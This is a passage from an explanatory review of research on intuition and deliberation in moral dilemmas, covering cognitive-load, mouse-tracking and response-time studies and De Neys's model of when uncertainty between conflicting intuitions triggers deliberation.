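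Participants in the second study judged whether the sacrifice was morally acceptable, instead of answering "Would you do it?" as in the first. The third study dealt with an objection to the confidence scale. Researchers usually tell participants that moral questions have no right answer, so it is unclear what it means to be "confident" in an answer. The third study therefore asked people how hard the decision was and how conflicted they felt, and averaged the two ratings.

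| Study by Białek and De Neys | People analysed | Refused a sacrifice, low load | Refused a sacrifice, high load | Extra doubt in conflict dilemmas (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: willingness, confidence | 191 | 20 | 29 | 0.66 |
| 2: acceptability, confidence | 141 | 44 | 22 | 0.64 |
| 3: acceptability, difficulty and conflict | 151 | 36 | 28 | 0.60 |

The last column gives the average for people who refused, with both load groups combined. The extra doubt was statistically significant in all three studies and did not differ significantly between the low-load and high-load groups in any of them. People who accepted the sacrifice showed the same pattern, though the problem with comparing "yes" and "no" answers applies to this result.

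Białek and De Neys conclude that people intuitively register both the harm and the lives it would save, as the hybrid model implies. They leave open whether deliberation then justifies an answer that has already come to mind, suppresses one of the two considerations, or weighs them against each other. They also leave open whether Greene's theory was ever serial, since one can read it as saying that people grasp both sides of a dilemma as soon as they understand it.

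### How much doubt might load have removed?

The conclusion depends on cognitive load having no effect, and failing to find an effect is weak evidence when the sample is small. Most people accepted these sacrifices. In Study 1, only 48 people refused and also gave a usable answer to a control dilemma.

A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives the drop in confidence a standard deviation of about 1.75 points across people. With about 20 people in one group and 28 in the other, the difference between the two average drops has a margin of error of about one point either way. The whole drop was only 0.66 points, so load could have removed all of it and Study 1 might easily have failed to detect that effect.

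Białek and De Neys therefore pooled the three studies, which gave them 175 people who had refused. The average drop was 0.63 points, and by the same calculation the margin of error on the difference between the load groups shrinks to just under half a point. The observed difference was small, so load probably did not remove the doubt entirely, but a reduction of a third could have gone undetected.

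They also computed a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two models and, unlike an ordinary significance test, can provide evidence that there is no effect. The data from people who refused were about 43 times as probable under a model in which only conflict affected doubt as under one in which load also changed the effect of conflict. For all participants together, the ratio was about 33.

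These ratios are large, but a ratio of 43 does not mean the odds are 43 to 1 that load had no effect. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival model predicts, and a model that allows for large effects scores poorly when the true effect is small. A model with such an interaction also normally includes a general effect of load on confidence, so part of the ratio may reflect only the absence of that general effect.

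Everyone judged two conflict dilemmas, and some people refused one sacrifice but accepted the other, so they count both as having refused and as having accepted. In Study 1, this was true of 26 of the 49 people who refused at least one sacrifice, and across the three studies it was true of 100 out of 179. It is hardly surprising that someone who would divert the fumes also sees a reason to use the dynamite. The 79 people who refused both sacrifices are more informative, and Białek and De Neys analysed them separately, but a group that small, spread over three studies and two levels of load, cannot rule out much.

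The results may also depend on the choice of dilemmas. Three of the four involve redirecting a threat, as in the switch case, whereas Greene's theory is mainly about cases like footbridge. People who refuse to pull a lever may notice the five lives easily, because so many others find the argument for pulling it persuasive, but people who refuse to push a man may not notice them as easily.

### Following the hand

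Confidence ratings come after the decision, so doubt might arise only when the experimenter asks about it. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* (Koop, 2013) looked for wavering during the decision by recording how people moved a computer mouse.

In the first of two experiments, 91 students read a dilemma and clicked on a box at the bottom of the screen. A proposed action then appeared, with "yes" in one upper corner and "no" in the other, and the computer recorded the position of the mouse 100 times a second until they clicked on an answer. If people must override a "no" before they can say "yes" to a personal dilemma, they should start moving the mouse towards "no" and then turn towards "yes". People who say "no" should move there fairly directly. Koop and a colleague had already seen such reversals when people chose between gambles.

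In Koop's personal dilemmas, the mouse crossed the midline between the two answers 0.94 times on average when people said "yes" and 1.03 times when they said "no", which is not a significant difference. The paths were about equally curved. Across all the personal dilemmas, "yes" answers took longer than "no" answers, at 4.2 seconds against 3.6, as in Greene's 2001 study. But this difference vanished once Koop removed the dilemmas in which almost everyone rejects the action, as it had in Greene's own data.

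Koop found no difference, but could show that the method was sensitive enough to detect one, because the students had also rated how difficult each dilemma was. On the dilemmas they found hard, their paths curved more and changed direction more often, whichever answer they gave. People who refused in a hard dilemma had therefore been drawn towards accepting.

The second experiment, with 96 students, was designed to be more likely to find support for the override account. Koop labelled each box with an action and its result, such as opening a hatch to save the crew, so that people could not decide in advance. Again, people did not swing from "no" to "yes". If anything, they changed direction more often when they refused, crossing the midline an average of 1.57 times in personal dilemmas, compared with 1.31 times when they accepted. Koop is cautious about this reversal because it largely disappears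 without a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone accepted the sacrifice.

Białek and De Neys cite Koop's work as showing more curvature in conflict dilemmas than in control problems, which overstates how closely its design matches their own. Koop compared personal with impersonal dilemmas, finding no difference in curvature in the first experiment, and then compared hard dilemmas with easy ones. The students also rated difficulty at the end, so they may have called a dilemma hard because they remembered hesitating over it. The result still counts against a strict sequence of "no" first and "yes" later, but it cannot distinguish the parallel architecture from the hybrid one, because the students were free to deliberate throughout.

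### What slow answers show

Slower answers were the other sign of conflict in the 2016 study, but in 2017 people who refused did not take significantly longer over conflict dilemmas than over no-conflict ones in any of the three studies with the dot patterns. Białek and De Neys suggest that response times had become too imprecise, because they now included time spent reading the second half of the story.

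Even where slow answers do appear, they are easy to misread. Greene took slow "yes" answers as a sign that people were overriding a "no". Jonathan Baron, Burcu Gürçay and two colleagues worked out a simpler explanation by treating moral dilemmas like questions in an ability test, where questions vary in difficulty and people vary in ability. Similarly, dilemmas differ in how strongly they discourage the utilitarian answer ("difficulty", or D), and people differ in how readily they give it ("ability", or A). "Ability" here means only a tendency to give that answer, not a skill.

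The Rasch model, which comes from the theory of such tests, gives the probability of a utilitarian answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D))

When the person's tendency equals the dilemma's difficulty, A − D is zero and p is 0.5. At A − D = 2, p is about 0.88, and at A − D = −2 it is about 0.12.

Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, applied a Rasch model to five existing data sets. With both answers combined, people were slowest when their tendency matched the item's difficulty, which is where they are torn. Within each answer, people were slowest when that answer was improbable for them under the model.

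Baron and Gürçay, in *Meta-analysis of response-time tests*, extended the analysis to 24 studies. Some used gruesome sacrificial dilemmas like Greene's, some used more realistic choices between harms, and some set a better outcome against a rule such as not lying under oath. For each study they fitted the equation

log RT = b₀ + b₁(A − D) + b₂U + b₃(A − D)U

where RT is the response time, and U is 1 for a utilitarian answer and −1 for a deontological one. The important number is b₂. When A and D match, the terms containing A − D vanish, and b₂ alone determines whether one answer takes longer than the other. If people reach the utilitarian answer by first overriding a deontological one, b₂ should be above zero. If the two answers compete on equal terms, it should be zero.

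For example, suppose that an answer takes 10 seconds when tendency and difficulty match, that b₁ and b₂ are zero, and that b₃ is −0.1.

| A − D | Chance of a utilitarian answer | Time for a utilitarian answer | Time for a deontological answer | Average over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 12.2 s | 8.2 s | 8.7 s |
| 0 | 50% | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| 2 | 88% | 8.2 s | 12.2 s | 8.7 s |

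The top row resembles a typical person facing the footbridge case. Utilitarian answers are rare and slow, as Greene expected, although nothing in the example slows utilitarian answers as such. In the bottom row, where most people would accept the sacrifice, deontological answers are rare and slow. A study that uses mainly dilemmas like footbridge will therefore find slow utilitarian answers even without an override. An override would show up in the middle row, where, with b₂ at 0.1, for example, utilitarian answers would take 11.1 seconds and deontological ones 9.0.

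Across the 24 studies, Baron and Gürçay estimated b₂ at zero, while b₃ was strongly negative, as in the example. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that utilitarian answers generally need an extra step.

Baron and Gürçay had not expected b₁ to differ from zero, but it was slightly positive. Further analysis showed that this was entirely due to differences between people. Those who gave more utilitarian answers took longer over both kinds of answer, perhaps, the researchers suggest, because they are more cautious. Baron and Gürçay reproduced the pattern in a simulation of gradual evidence gathering by letting the amount of evidence needed for a decision vary with A − D. Anyone who compared only the average times of people who often accept sacrifices and people who rarely do could easily mistake the effect of this caution for time spent overcoming an intuition.

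The meta-analysis is stronger evidence about the order of the two answers than about what produces them. A conflict between two equally strong intuitions would take time to resolve, and so would a conflict between an intuition and reasoning that started at the same time. A slow answer shows that someone found it hard to choose but not that they were deliberating, so response times cannot replace an experiment that interferes with deliberation.

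### Conflict in dilemmas of the footbridge kind

Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) combined several of these ideas in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*. They cite the published version of the meta-analysis, which covers 26 data sets, and set out to vary the difficulty of a dilemma. All their dilemmas involved killing someone at close quarters as a means of saving others, which Białek and De Neys had not tested because their dilemmas used levers and switches.

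In the study's basic case, five people have fallen into a shark pool at an aquarium, and you can save them by pushing in a bystander with a nosebleed, whose blood will draw the sharks away. Other cases add incentives to kill. The victim may be about to die anyway, or preparing to throw a grenade at the five. In the case with the strongest incentive, a technician with an incurable, highly contagious infection has walked into a stadium, and killing him by lethal injection would save 100,000 people. Participants rated each killing on a four-point scale from "totally wrong" to "totally right", then rated how much conflict they had felt, also on a four-point scale.

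As intended, more people approved when the incentives were stronger. In all three studies (100, 80 and 284 participants), people who answered "totally wrong" or "totally right" reported less conflict than people who chose an answer in between. In the shark case, people who leaned towards approval felt more conflicted, while in the grenade and stadium cases, people who leaned towards disapproval did. This is what the Rasch approach would suggest, since the more conflicted people in each case were leaning away from the answer the story encouraged.

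In the third study, half the participants also had to remember five dots in a four-by-four grid. The relation between participants' answers and the conflict they reported looked the same with and without this memory task, so people did not need their full working memory to report feeling conflicted about killing in a footbridge-style dilemma.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. "More wrong than right" is already a hesitant answer, so we would expect people who chose it to report more conflict than people who chose "totally wrong". The study had no dilemmas in which avoiding harm also saved the most lives, so it cannot show how much of the conflict came from the lives at stake and how much from the unpleasantness of the story. Response times also did not follow the same curve as reported conflict. In the one study that timed each answer, in three of the five cases, people who called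 the killing "totally right" took longer without reporting more conflict. The correlation between time and conflict was only 0.28, so neither is a safe substitute for the other.

Rosas and colleagues argue that the corrective model cannot explain why conflict varies, because every case has the same sort of killing on one side and a clear benefit on the other. This argument is incomplete, because a defender could reply that saving 100,000 people provides a stronger deliberative argument than saving five, and that conflict fades once one side is clearly stronger. It is harder for the corrective model to explain why the pattern persists under cognitive load.

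The results also qualify the claim that people sense a conflict when they refuse. Many of those who found it "totally wrong" to push the bystander to the sharks reported little or no conflict. On the energy measure described earlier, we would expect this from someone with a strong aversion to the act and a weak attraction to the benefit.

### Missing signs of conflict

Not everyone shows signs of sensing conflict, even in the logic puzzles. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman tested 109 adolescents with an average age of 13 and 126 with an average age of 16. Confidence fell by 10% on conflict problems in the older group but by only 4% in the younger. When the younger group gave the tempting answer on the first problem they solved, their confidence showed no detectable drop. The researchers had predicted this, because the brain's capacity to monitor conflict matures late. Another possibility is that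 the principle behind the right answer has to become familiar before a violation of it can feel wrong. Either way, people develop the sense of conflict, and understanding the question isn't enough to produce it.

Average confidence can also drop when many people sense no conflict. If a third of those who refuse a sacrifice lose two points of confidence and the rest lose none, the average drop is 0.67 points, almost exactly what Białek and De Neys found in Study 1. Their data therefore show that some people who refuse register the conflict, but not that most do, and participants varied widely enough that many may not have.

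People could also be sensitive to the numbers without feeling torn. Harm and numbers both count against the sacrifice in the no-conflict dilemmas, but only harm does in the conflict dilemmas. Someone might therefore be less confident in a conflict dilemma just because they have one reason to refuse instead of two. A neutral dilemma, such as killing one person to save one other, would help to test whether people feel torn, because confidence should be lower in the conflict dilemma than in the neutral one only if the chance to save five lives inclines people to accept.

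The direct ratings in Study 3 are some evidence that people sense the conflict, since those who refused the sacrifice reported feeling more conflicted when it would save more lives. But the question prompted them by asking whether they had considered a different decision. Conflict ratings also averaged about 4 out of 7 in the no-conflict dilemmas, where both considerations favoured refusing, so part of what participants reported as conflict may just be distress that someone will die whatever they do.

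The most serious objection is that remembering five dots makes deliberation harder but doesn't prevent it. Białek and De Neys set no time limit, and people under high load typically spent around 15 seconds or more on the second half of a dilemma, which is long enough to rehearse the dots, think briefly about the patients, and go back to the dots. Seeing that five is more than one takes very little thought, so a person could manage it with whatever working memory the dots leave free. In that case, a parallel architecture with a small contribution from deliberation would predict the same results as the hybrid one.

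One reply is that thinking that needs so little working memory counts as intuition as psychologists use the term. By that standard the hybrid account is correct, but partly by definition, and the claim that the process is also fast remains untested because there was no deadline. A more substantial reply, from Białek and De Neys, is that the same dot task has impaired performance on syllogisms, the bat-and-ball problem and other puzzles, so it does interfere with reasoning that depends on working memory.

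It is less clear whether the load interfered with moral reasoning in these studies. In Studies 2 and 3, load did not reduce the number of people who accepted the sacrifice, so the moral answers give no independent sign that it interfered. In Study 1 it did reduce that number, and the doubt remained. This combination would support the hybrid account, because it suggests that the load was demanding enough to affect moral decisions but did not stop people from sensing the conflict. But Study 1 also had the fewest people who refused, and its margin of error was larger than the doubt it measured.

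## What switches deliberation on and off

If people register a moral conflict even while they are remembering dots, this helps explain how they switch from intuitive to deliberative thinking, which is an old problem for theories that distinguish the two.

On the corrective model, the case for pushing the man off the footbridge comes to mind only through deliberation. Someone who has just read the dilemma therefore has only one intuition, "don't push". If this intuition conflicts with the answer they would reach by deliberating, they have good reason to stop and think. But they can't notice the conflict, because they don't have that answer until they deliberate.

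De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this problem the switch issue. He blames it on the exclusivity assumption, that intuition cannot produce one of the two competing answers. The problem isn't limited to moral psychology, since theories of logical errors and of sharing money with strangers have often rested on the same assumption.

Deliberation is easy to explain when no answer comes to mind, because the person has to work one out. It is also easy to explain when new information contradicts a person's first answer. For example, someone who hears that a new colleague is named Sue will expect a woman, and will start to wonder when an office-mate mentions that Sue is a man. Deliberation is harder to explain when an answer comes readily and nobody contradicts it.

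### Five accounts that De Neys rejects

In the traditional account, System 2 monitors intuitive answers and intervenes when one conflicts with its own. De Neys objects that this is circular, because System 2 must already have worked out its own answer to detect the conflict. Either System 2 was running all along, or a homunculus knew when to activate it.

A popular solution is to suppose that System 2 normally runs in a low-effort mode, which is enough to detect conflict and trigger effortful deliberation. De Neys and a colleague defended a version of this in 2008, and he now calls it patchwork. If the low-effort mode can produce an answer that conflicts with the intuition, that answer isn't demanding, and even people with little working memory should reach it. If it can't, there is still nothing to compare the intuition with.

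Other theorists propose that a third system makes the comparison automatically and blocks the intuitive answer when it finds a conflict. System 2 then no longer has to make the comparison, but it still has to produce an answer before the third system can detect a conflict.

The parallel architecture, in which both systems run all the time, needs no switch, but De Neys thinks it would waste a great deal of effort because intuition alone is usually good enough. He also sees a timing problem, because people could detect a conflict only by waiting for the slow answer, and if they always waited, they could never act quickly.

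Finally, perhaps people never switch to deliberation by themselves, and deliberate only when they have no intuition or when someone tells them to. De Neys grants that this account, unlike the others, is coherent. It explains why some people go with their first answer, but it doesn't explain how some reach the other answer without prompting.

De Neys concludes that the switch has to depend on intuitive processing alone, and that intuition must be able to supply both answers. This conclusion is conditional, because a theorist can keep exclusivity by accepting that people have no reliable internal signal for when to think. But De Neys also doubts exclusivity on the evidence. He cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which hindering deliberation on classic reasoning puzzles lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%, so most of the correct answers did not depend on much deliberation.

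But his argument against the low-effort account is weaker than it looks. In his reply to critics, he concedes that he has no strict line between intuition and deliberation, so the difference between effortless and low-effort monitoring is "purely theoretical". Someone could accept nearly everything in his model, change only the label, and hold that a little deliberation is enough to see that five is more than one.

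### How the model works

De Neys builds on earlier proposals, such as Pennycook's three-stage model. In the first stage, a problem brings several intuitive answers to mind. In the second, the person may detect a conflict between them. A detected conflict leads to the third stage, deliberation, which either justifies the first answer or overturns it. De Neys adds a rule for how much conflict is needed to start deliberation and a rule for when deliberation stops.

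1. The problem brings intuitions to mind. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which can grow, peak and fade.
2. Without effort, the person keeps track of how close the strengths are. For two intuitions with strengths I1 and I2, the uncertainty is U = 1 − |I1 − I2|.
3. If U rises above a threshold d, deliberation starts.
4. Deliberation changes the strengths, which changes U. Once U falls below d, deliberation stops.

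In a moral dilemma, learning that someone will die can prompt the intuition "not acceptable", and learning that five others will otherwise die can prompt the intuition "acceptable". The intuitions are numbered 1 and 2 only to show which came first.

According to De Neys, the strength of an intuition comes mainly from practice. An answer that people once had to work out becomes automatic after enough repetition. Adults, for example, know that 3 × 10 is 30 without adding up tens. Most adults have also encountered the idea that saving more people is better often enough for it to come to mind automatically, though some have encountered it more often than others.

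Suppose d is 0.6. Intuitions of 0.8 and 0.7 give U = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the person deliberates. Intuitions of 0.9 and 0.2 give U = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the person gives the stronger answer without deliberating. They may still feel slight doubt, so the model allows for people who sense a conflict but don't act on it.

The following invented case traces one person through the footbridge dilemma.

| Moment | "Don't push" | "Push" | U | Deliberating? |
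|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures the push | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| Takes in the five lives | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Reflects that the man never agreed to this | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Finds that reason convincing | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.55 | No |

After deliberating, the person refuses to push. They could also have decided to push if their reasons had weakened the intuition against it. In De Neys's account, people can use deliberation to suppress an intuition, look for arguments in its favour, or work out a new answer step by step. He stresses that none of these guarantees a better answer.

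With d at 0.6, thinking stops when the strengths are more than 0.4 apart. The person in the table begins deliberating with "don't push" ahead by 0.1, so they stop and refuse if that lead grows by a little over 0.3. They stop and push only if the balance shifts the other way by more than 0.5. If the strengths change smoothly, they must become equal during that shift, and U then reaches its maximum of 1. Other things being equal, then, people should take longer to reverse an intuition than to confirm it, and should feel more torn before reversing it.

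Deliberation may raise uncertainty before lowering it. De Neys describes someone who searches for a reason to support the slightly stronger of two intuitions and finds none. That intuition weakens until the two are closer in strength, so the person becomes less certain and thinks harder.

### Making the intuitions compete

Researchers had seldom tested the central prediction by changing how strongly two intuitions compete. The preprint *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* reports such an experiment, in which 263 people answered puzzles like the one about Jo, the beer-drinking engineering student. Some descriptions suggested two groups instead of one, and the make-up of the sample could favour either group. When the intuitions competed more, people took longer, felt less confident, and took more account of the make-up of the sample.

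These results fit the model, but they also have a simpler explanation. A description that points both ways gives people little information, so they have more reason to rely on the sample even if they never deliberate. Longer response times can't distinguish between the two explanations, because any close decision takes longer, as Baron and Gürçay's analysis of moral dilemmas showed. An experiment that added cognitive load could help distinguish them, since load should reduce the effect if deliberation is what makes people use the sample more.

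An earlier study, *Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning* (2017), varied the order in which people received the information to try to change the strength of each intuition. The order had opposite effects on people's initial and final answers, which nobody had predicted. The paper explains this by supposing that intuitions grow, peak and decay, and De Neys's model now includes that idea. The idea is reasonable, but it was proposed after the data were collected. If strengths can rise and fall freely, the model can fit a great many results, so the strengths need to be measured independently of the answers the model is meant to explain.

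### Weak intuitions, strong intuitions and missing ones

Uncertainty (U) depends only on the difference in strength between the two intuitions. Two intuitions with a strength of 0.9 therefore produce the same uncertainty as two with a strength of 0.1, whereas Botvinick's conflict-monitoring formula gives the two pairs different values.

De Neys admits that his formula is probably too simple here, since people might well save their effort for intense conflicts. He suggests multiplying it by the strengths of the two intuitions, which gives U = (1 − |I1 − I2|) × I1 × I2. The table compares the three measures.

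| Strengths | De Neys's U | Product of strengths | Weighted U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted version handles the second row better but the last two worse. De Neys wants the model to predict deliberation when no intuition comes to mind or when there is only one weak intuition, and his original formula does. The weighted version gives zero in both cases because at least one of the strengths it multiplies is zero.

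Someone may have weak intuitions about a dilemma because they hardly care who dies, or because the situation is so strange that they have no idea what to think. The first person probably won't bother to deliberate, while the second has a good reason to. But their intuitions could be equally weak, so a formula that uses only the strengths of the two conflicting intuitions can't tell these people apart.

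De Neys mentions other possible refinements, all as questions for experiments. Leanings that swing back and forth might prompt more thought than leanings that converge steadily. With three options, the gap between the two strongest may matter more than the overall spread. Strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 are as spread out as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, but only the first set leaves the person torn.

The fifth row of the table matters more for moral judgment. A single intuition of 0.9 gives a U of 0.1, far below the threshold, whether the intuition is right or wrong. Someone who grew up among people who all treated a cruel custom as normal may find it plainly acceptable and have no competing intuition. On this model, they will never deliberate about the custom unless something external, such as another person's objection, prompts them to. Hare had already noticed this problem with relying on conflict as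 the only signal.

De Neys accepts that the switch can fail in this way. A person without the second intuition can't tell that they should deliberate, and he claims only to have explained how people can sometimes tell this.

How often people have the second intuition is therefore crucial. De Neys acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for his account of how such intuitions become automatic, though some training studies look promising. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* argues that in logic puzzles a "logical intuition" can appear or disappear depending on the person and the item. Other critics have pointed out that nobody can have memorised the answer to a bat-and-ball problem with new numbers. People may instead have learned to distrust questions of that kind, in which case the competing intuition is only "not 10 cents". That would be enough to start deliberation, but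 it is much less than having both answers in mind. Moral dilemmas are less of a problem for De Neys's account, because people can apply "more lives is better" to new numbers with almost no calculation.

### When thinking doesn't settle the matter

Under the stated stopping rule, deliberation continues as long as uncertainty (U) exceeds the threshold (d), so someone who weighs killing against letting die and remains evenly torn would never stop deliberating.

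De Neys replies that people can't think forever and that other things demand their attention. He suggests that a person who gets nowhere may lose interest, which could weaken both intuitions and so reduce the uncertainty (U). Under his main formula, however, this would increase U. If strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 both fall by half, to 0.4 and 0.35, the gap between them shrinks and U rises from 0.9 to 0.95. U falls only with the weighted version, from 0.50 to 0.13.

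Letting the threshold move is simpler. In the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, which De Neys mentions as a possible way to formalise this, people settle for less confidence the longer they think. If the threshold d starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.1 every ten seconds while uncertainty U stays at 0.95, d will have passed U after forty seconds. The person then answers, though they are as torn as when they began. Under this model, a long deliberation is not evidence that someone has resolved the conflict.

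In *When a thinker does not want to think*, Sirota proposes that motivation also changes the threshold for deliberating. Someone who must defend their answer in public might deliberate at a U of 0.4, while someone filling in a survey for a small payment might not deliberate even at 0.9. In *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*, Pennycook (2023) argues that deliberation and uncertainty can occur without each other, and that a person may decide not to think about a problem because it is too complicated.

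De Neys welcomes most of this, and it brings his model close to the theory that people weigh the expected value of control against the effort it takes. He notes that if this effort affects whether deliberation starts at all, people must be able to estimate it intuitively, or the original puzzle returns. They might do so by remembering how worthwhile thinking was on similar occasions.

Each addition makes the model more believable but harder to refute. If someone has two equally strong intuitions and doesn't deliberate, a researcher can now conclude that the person's threshold for deliberating was high. That explains the result only if the researcher manipulated the threshold, for example with a reward, or measured it on other problems.

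### A second system or a higher boundary

In one of the 34 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with De Neys's article, Braem and colleagues agree that people monitor uncertainty, but see no need for a separate system that the uncertainty switches on. On their account, described earlier, a conflict raises the amount of evidence a person requires before deciding. It might also redirect attention, or lead the person to run through the decision several times in their head to see whether they keep reaching the same answer.

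The account also answers De Neys's objection about timing, because support for the fast and slow responses builds up at the same time.

De Neys replies that he never claimed intuition and deliberation differ in kind. He argues that whether they are two processes or one process at two intensities, something has to determine when to shift from intuition to deliberation. He considers the question of how many processes there are neither answerable nor important.

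De Neys is right that the boundary account needs a trigger too, and the same U could serve as one. But whether there is one process or two has practical consequences. If deliberation only prolongs a decision, it can give more weight to considerations that were already influencing it, but it could not easily supply an argument that had never occurred to the person. And if people learn when to be cautious, as Braem and colleagues hold, the threshold someone learns from trick questions may poorly predict how they treat moral ones. De Neys himself expects d to differ between subjects and even between tasks.

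Several groups have since compared the two pictures by fitting models to data. *Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, including De Neys, 2025) used experiments in which people answered a reasoning problem twice, first under a strict time limit and then with as much time as they liked. Each model was a race model, in which evidence for each answer accumulated separately until the evidence for one reached a boundary. The default model used the same settings for both attempts. Other models let the settings change when people had time to think, and a further group made that change depend on people's confidence in their first answer.

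The default model fitted best for about 70% of people. For a minority, the best fit came from a model in which first-round confidence set the boundary for the second round, roughly the mechanism Braem and colleagues describe. The team calls the results preliminary. The measure of fit, the Bayesian Information Criterion, also penalises each extra parameter, so a model with a confidence trigger is selected only when a person's data clearly favour it. And because the experimenters made everyone look at each problem twice, the data cannot show who would have gone back to it unprompted.

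In a later preprint, *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and De Neys report that all six of their models reproduced the main patterns in answers to bat-and-ball problems, and that even the simplest captured many of them. They conclude that the verbal theories, which include De Neys's own model, do not determine which mechanism is at work.

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks in 60 problems. Each problem showed predictions from four experts, along with how accurate each expert had been in the past. The researchers told 67 people to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time. The second group took longer, and their choices came closer to what probability theory recommends.

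People in the reflective group were no more likely than those in the other group to use step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who has a preference. This is evidence against deliberation being a separate, rule-following process. In both groups, the model that best fitted most people had all the evidence interacting at once until it settled into a coherent picture. So people can improve their decisions by thinking longer, even when they use the same process. The experiment doesn't show what starts deliberation, because the instructions prompted it. Stock tips are also much easier to combine than the harm of killing one person and the benefit of saving five, so the result may not apply to moral dilemmas.

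### Feelings of rightness and doubt

Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, object that psychologists already had an explanation for when people deliberate. Intuitive answers come with a feeling of rightness. When the feeling is strong, people usually accept the answer, and when it is weak, they are more likely to think again. A conflict between answers weakens the feeling, but so can other things, such as disfluency, when an answer comes slowly or with difficulty.

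The account seems to escape the puzzle without giving up exclusivity. A person needs only one answer to feel uneasy about it.

De Neys replies that disfluency by itself explains nothing, because the same tempting answer wouldn't come less easily in a conflict problem than in its control unless something were competing with it. This is a good reply for experiments that compare such problems. It doesn't show that every trigger requires a competitor, and his own formula implies that some don't, since a lone intuition with a strength of 0.2 gives an uncertainty (U) of 0.8. He agrees that the model needs another route for outside influences, such as an instruction to think carefully, perhaps one that lowers the threshold for deliberation.

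Newman and Thompson also argue that a mechanism which registers only uncertainty cannot account for feelings of wrongness, in which a person is certain that something is wrong. A firefighter may suddenly be certain that something is amiss and that everyone must leave the building. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Botswana is can still be sure that it isn't Edinburgh.

De Neys would model the Botswana case as an answer with very low strength, which leaves uncertainty high and makes the person search for the right one. This account doesn't fit the firefighter, who leaves without deliberating. Alternatively, "get out" could itself be a strong intuition with no competitor. The model can then describe both cases, but only once someone has decided which responses count as intuitions. De Neys offers to revise the model if feelings of wrongness turn out to predict rethinking in a way that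 uncertainty does not.

Newman and Thompson disagree less with De Neys about consciousness. They think it is unclear whether people would be aware of the signal he proposes. He answers that people are aware of it and can report it as a confidence rating, although they may not know why they are unsure. But he doesn't think the signal has to be an emotion.

Cortial, Prado and Caparos, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, think that doubt is an emotion and that theories of reasoning have been reluctant to admit it. *Why thinking hard feels bad* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments in which the three researchers tested this idea with logical arguments whose believability sometimes clashed with their validity. After each argument, people rated how blocked and confused they felt and how unpleasant the thinking was, and these ratings were combined into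 a doubt score. Conflict raised the score. In the second experiment, people had under three seconds to give an initial answer, then rated their doubt, and then had unlimited time to reconsider. Those with more doubt thought for longer and were more likely to change their answer.

People with mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep their answer, while people with intense doubt thought for much longer and often switched. We would expect roughly this pattern from De Neys's formula, because when U is just above the threshold, a small shift toward the leading intuition is enough to end deliberation, whereas when U is near 1, people can settle on either answer.

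It is less clear whether doubt has to feel unpleasant to prompt deliberation. A score that combines confusion and unpleasantness can't show which of them makes people reconsider the problem, and purely cognitive uncertainty would also raise the confusion ratings. If reducing the unpleasant feeling without changing people's confidence also made them deliberate less, that would be better evidence that the feeling matters. In moral dilemmas, the thought of the killing is unpleasant from the start, so if discomfort in general prompts deliberation, a gruesome story could make people deliberate even when both considerations favour the same answer.

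### Having an intuition and acting on it

Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, accepts De Neys's argument about how answers arise but notes that it doesn't cover how people choose between them. Both answers must come to mind intuitively if people are to detect a conflict, but it doesn't follow that people choose both intuitively. Perhaps everyone who reads the footbridge case briefly thinks of pushing, but only those who deliberate choose it. The switch would then work as De Neys describes, and exclusivity would still hold for the choice of an answer.

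Dewey doesn't defend such a strict rule, and agrees that researchers have often misjudged which answers are intuitive. She proposes asking which answers are *more likely* to result from deliberation, because without some such classification nobody could compare the two kinds of thinking. De Neys mostly agrees. He claims only that intuition can produce either answer, not that it always will, and he notes that correct answers to logic puzzles are still slightly more common after people deliberate.

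A modest version of the corrective model could still be true. People may sense both sides of a dilemma at once, start to deliberate because of it, and still choose the utilitarian answer more often after deliberating. The drops in confidence under cognitive load are compatible with this, since they show which considerations people register, not which answer they would end up choosing. To test this, researchers have to record people's answers both before and after they deliberate.

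## Whether more time to think changes the verdict

Most experiments on this question compare groups instead of tracking whether each person's answer changes. Researchers make deliberation harder for some participants, or encourage it in others, and count how many in each group accept the sacrifice. If people reach the utilitarian answer by correcting a "do not harm" intuition, those with little time or working memory available should accept fewer sacrifices than those who can think freely.

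### Early support for correction

*Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (2008), which Greene had cited in defence of his theory, was the first well-known attempt. Its 82 participants read dilemmas of the footbridge kind, and those under load also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared in a stream of digits beneath the text. The researchers expected this task to make utilitarian answers slower, rarer or both. It slowed them by about 0.75 seconds on average but did not significantly change how many sacrifices people accepted.

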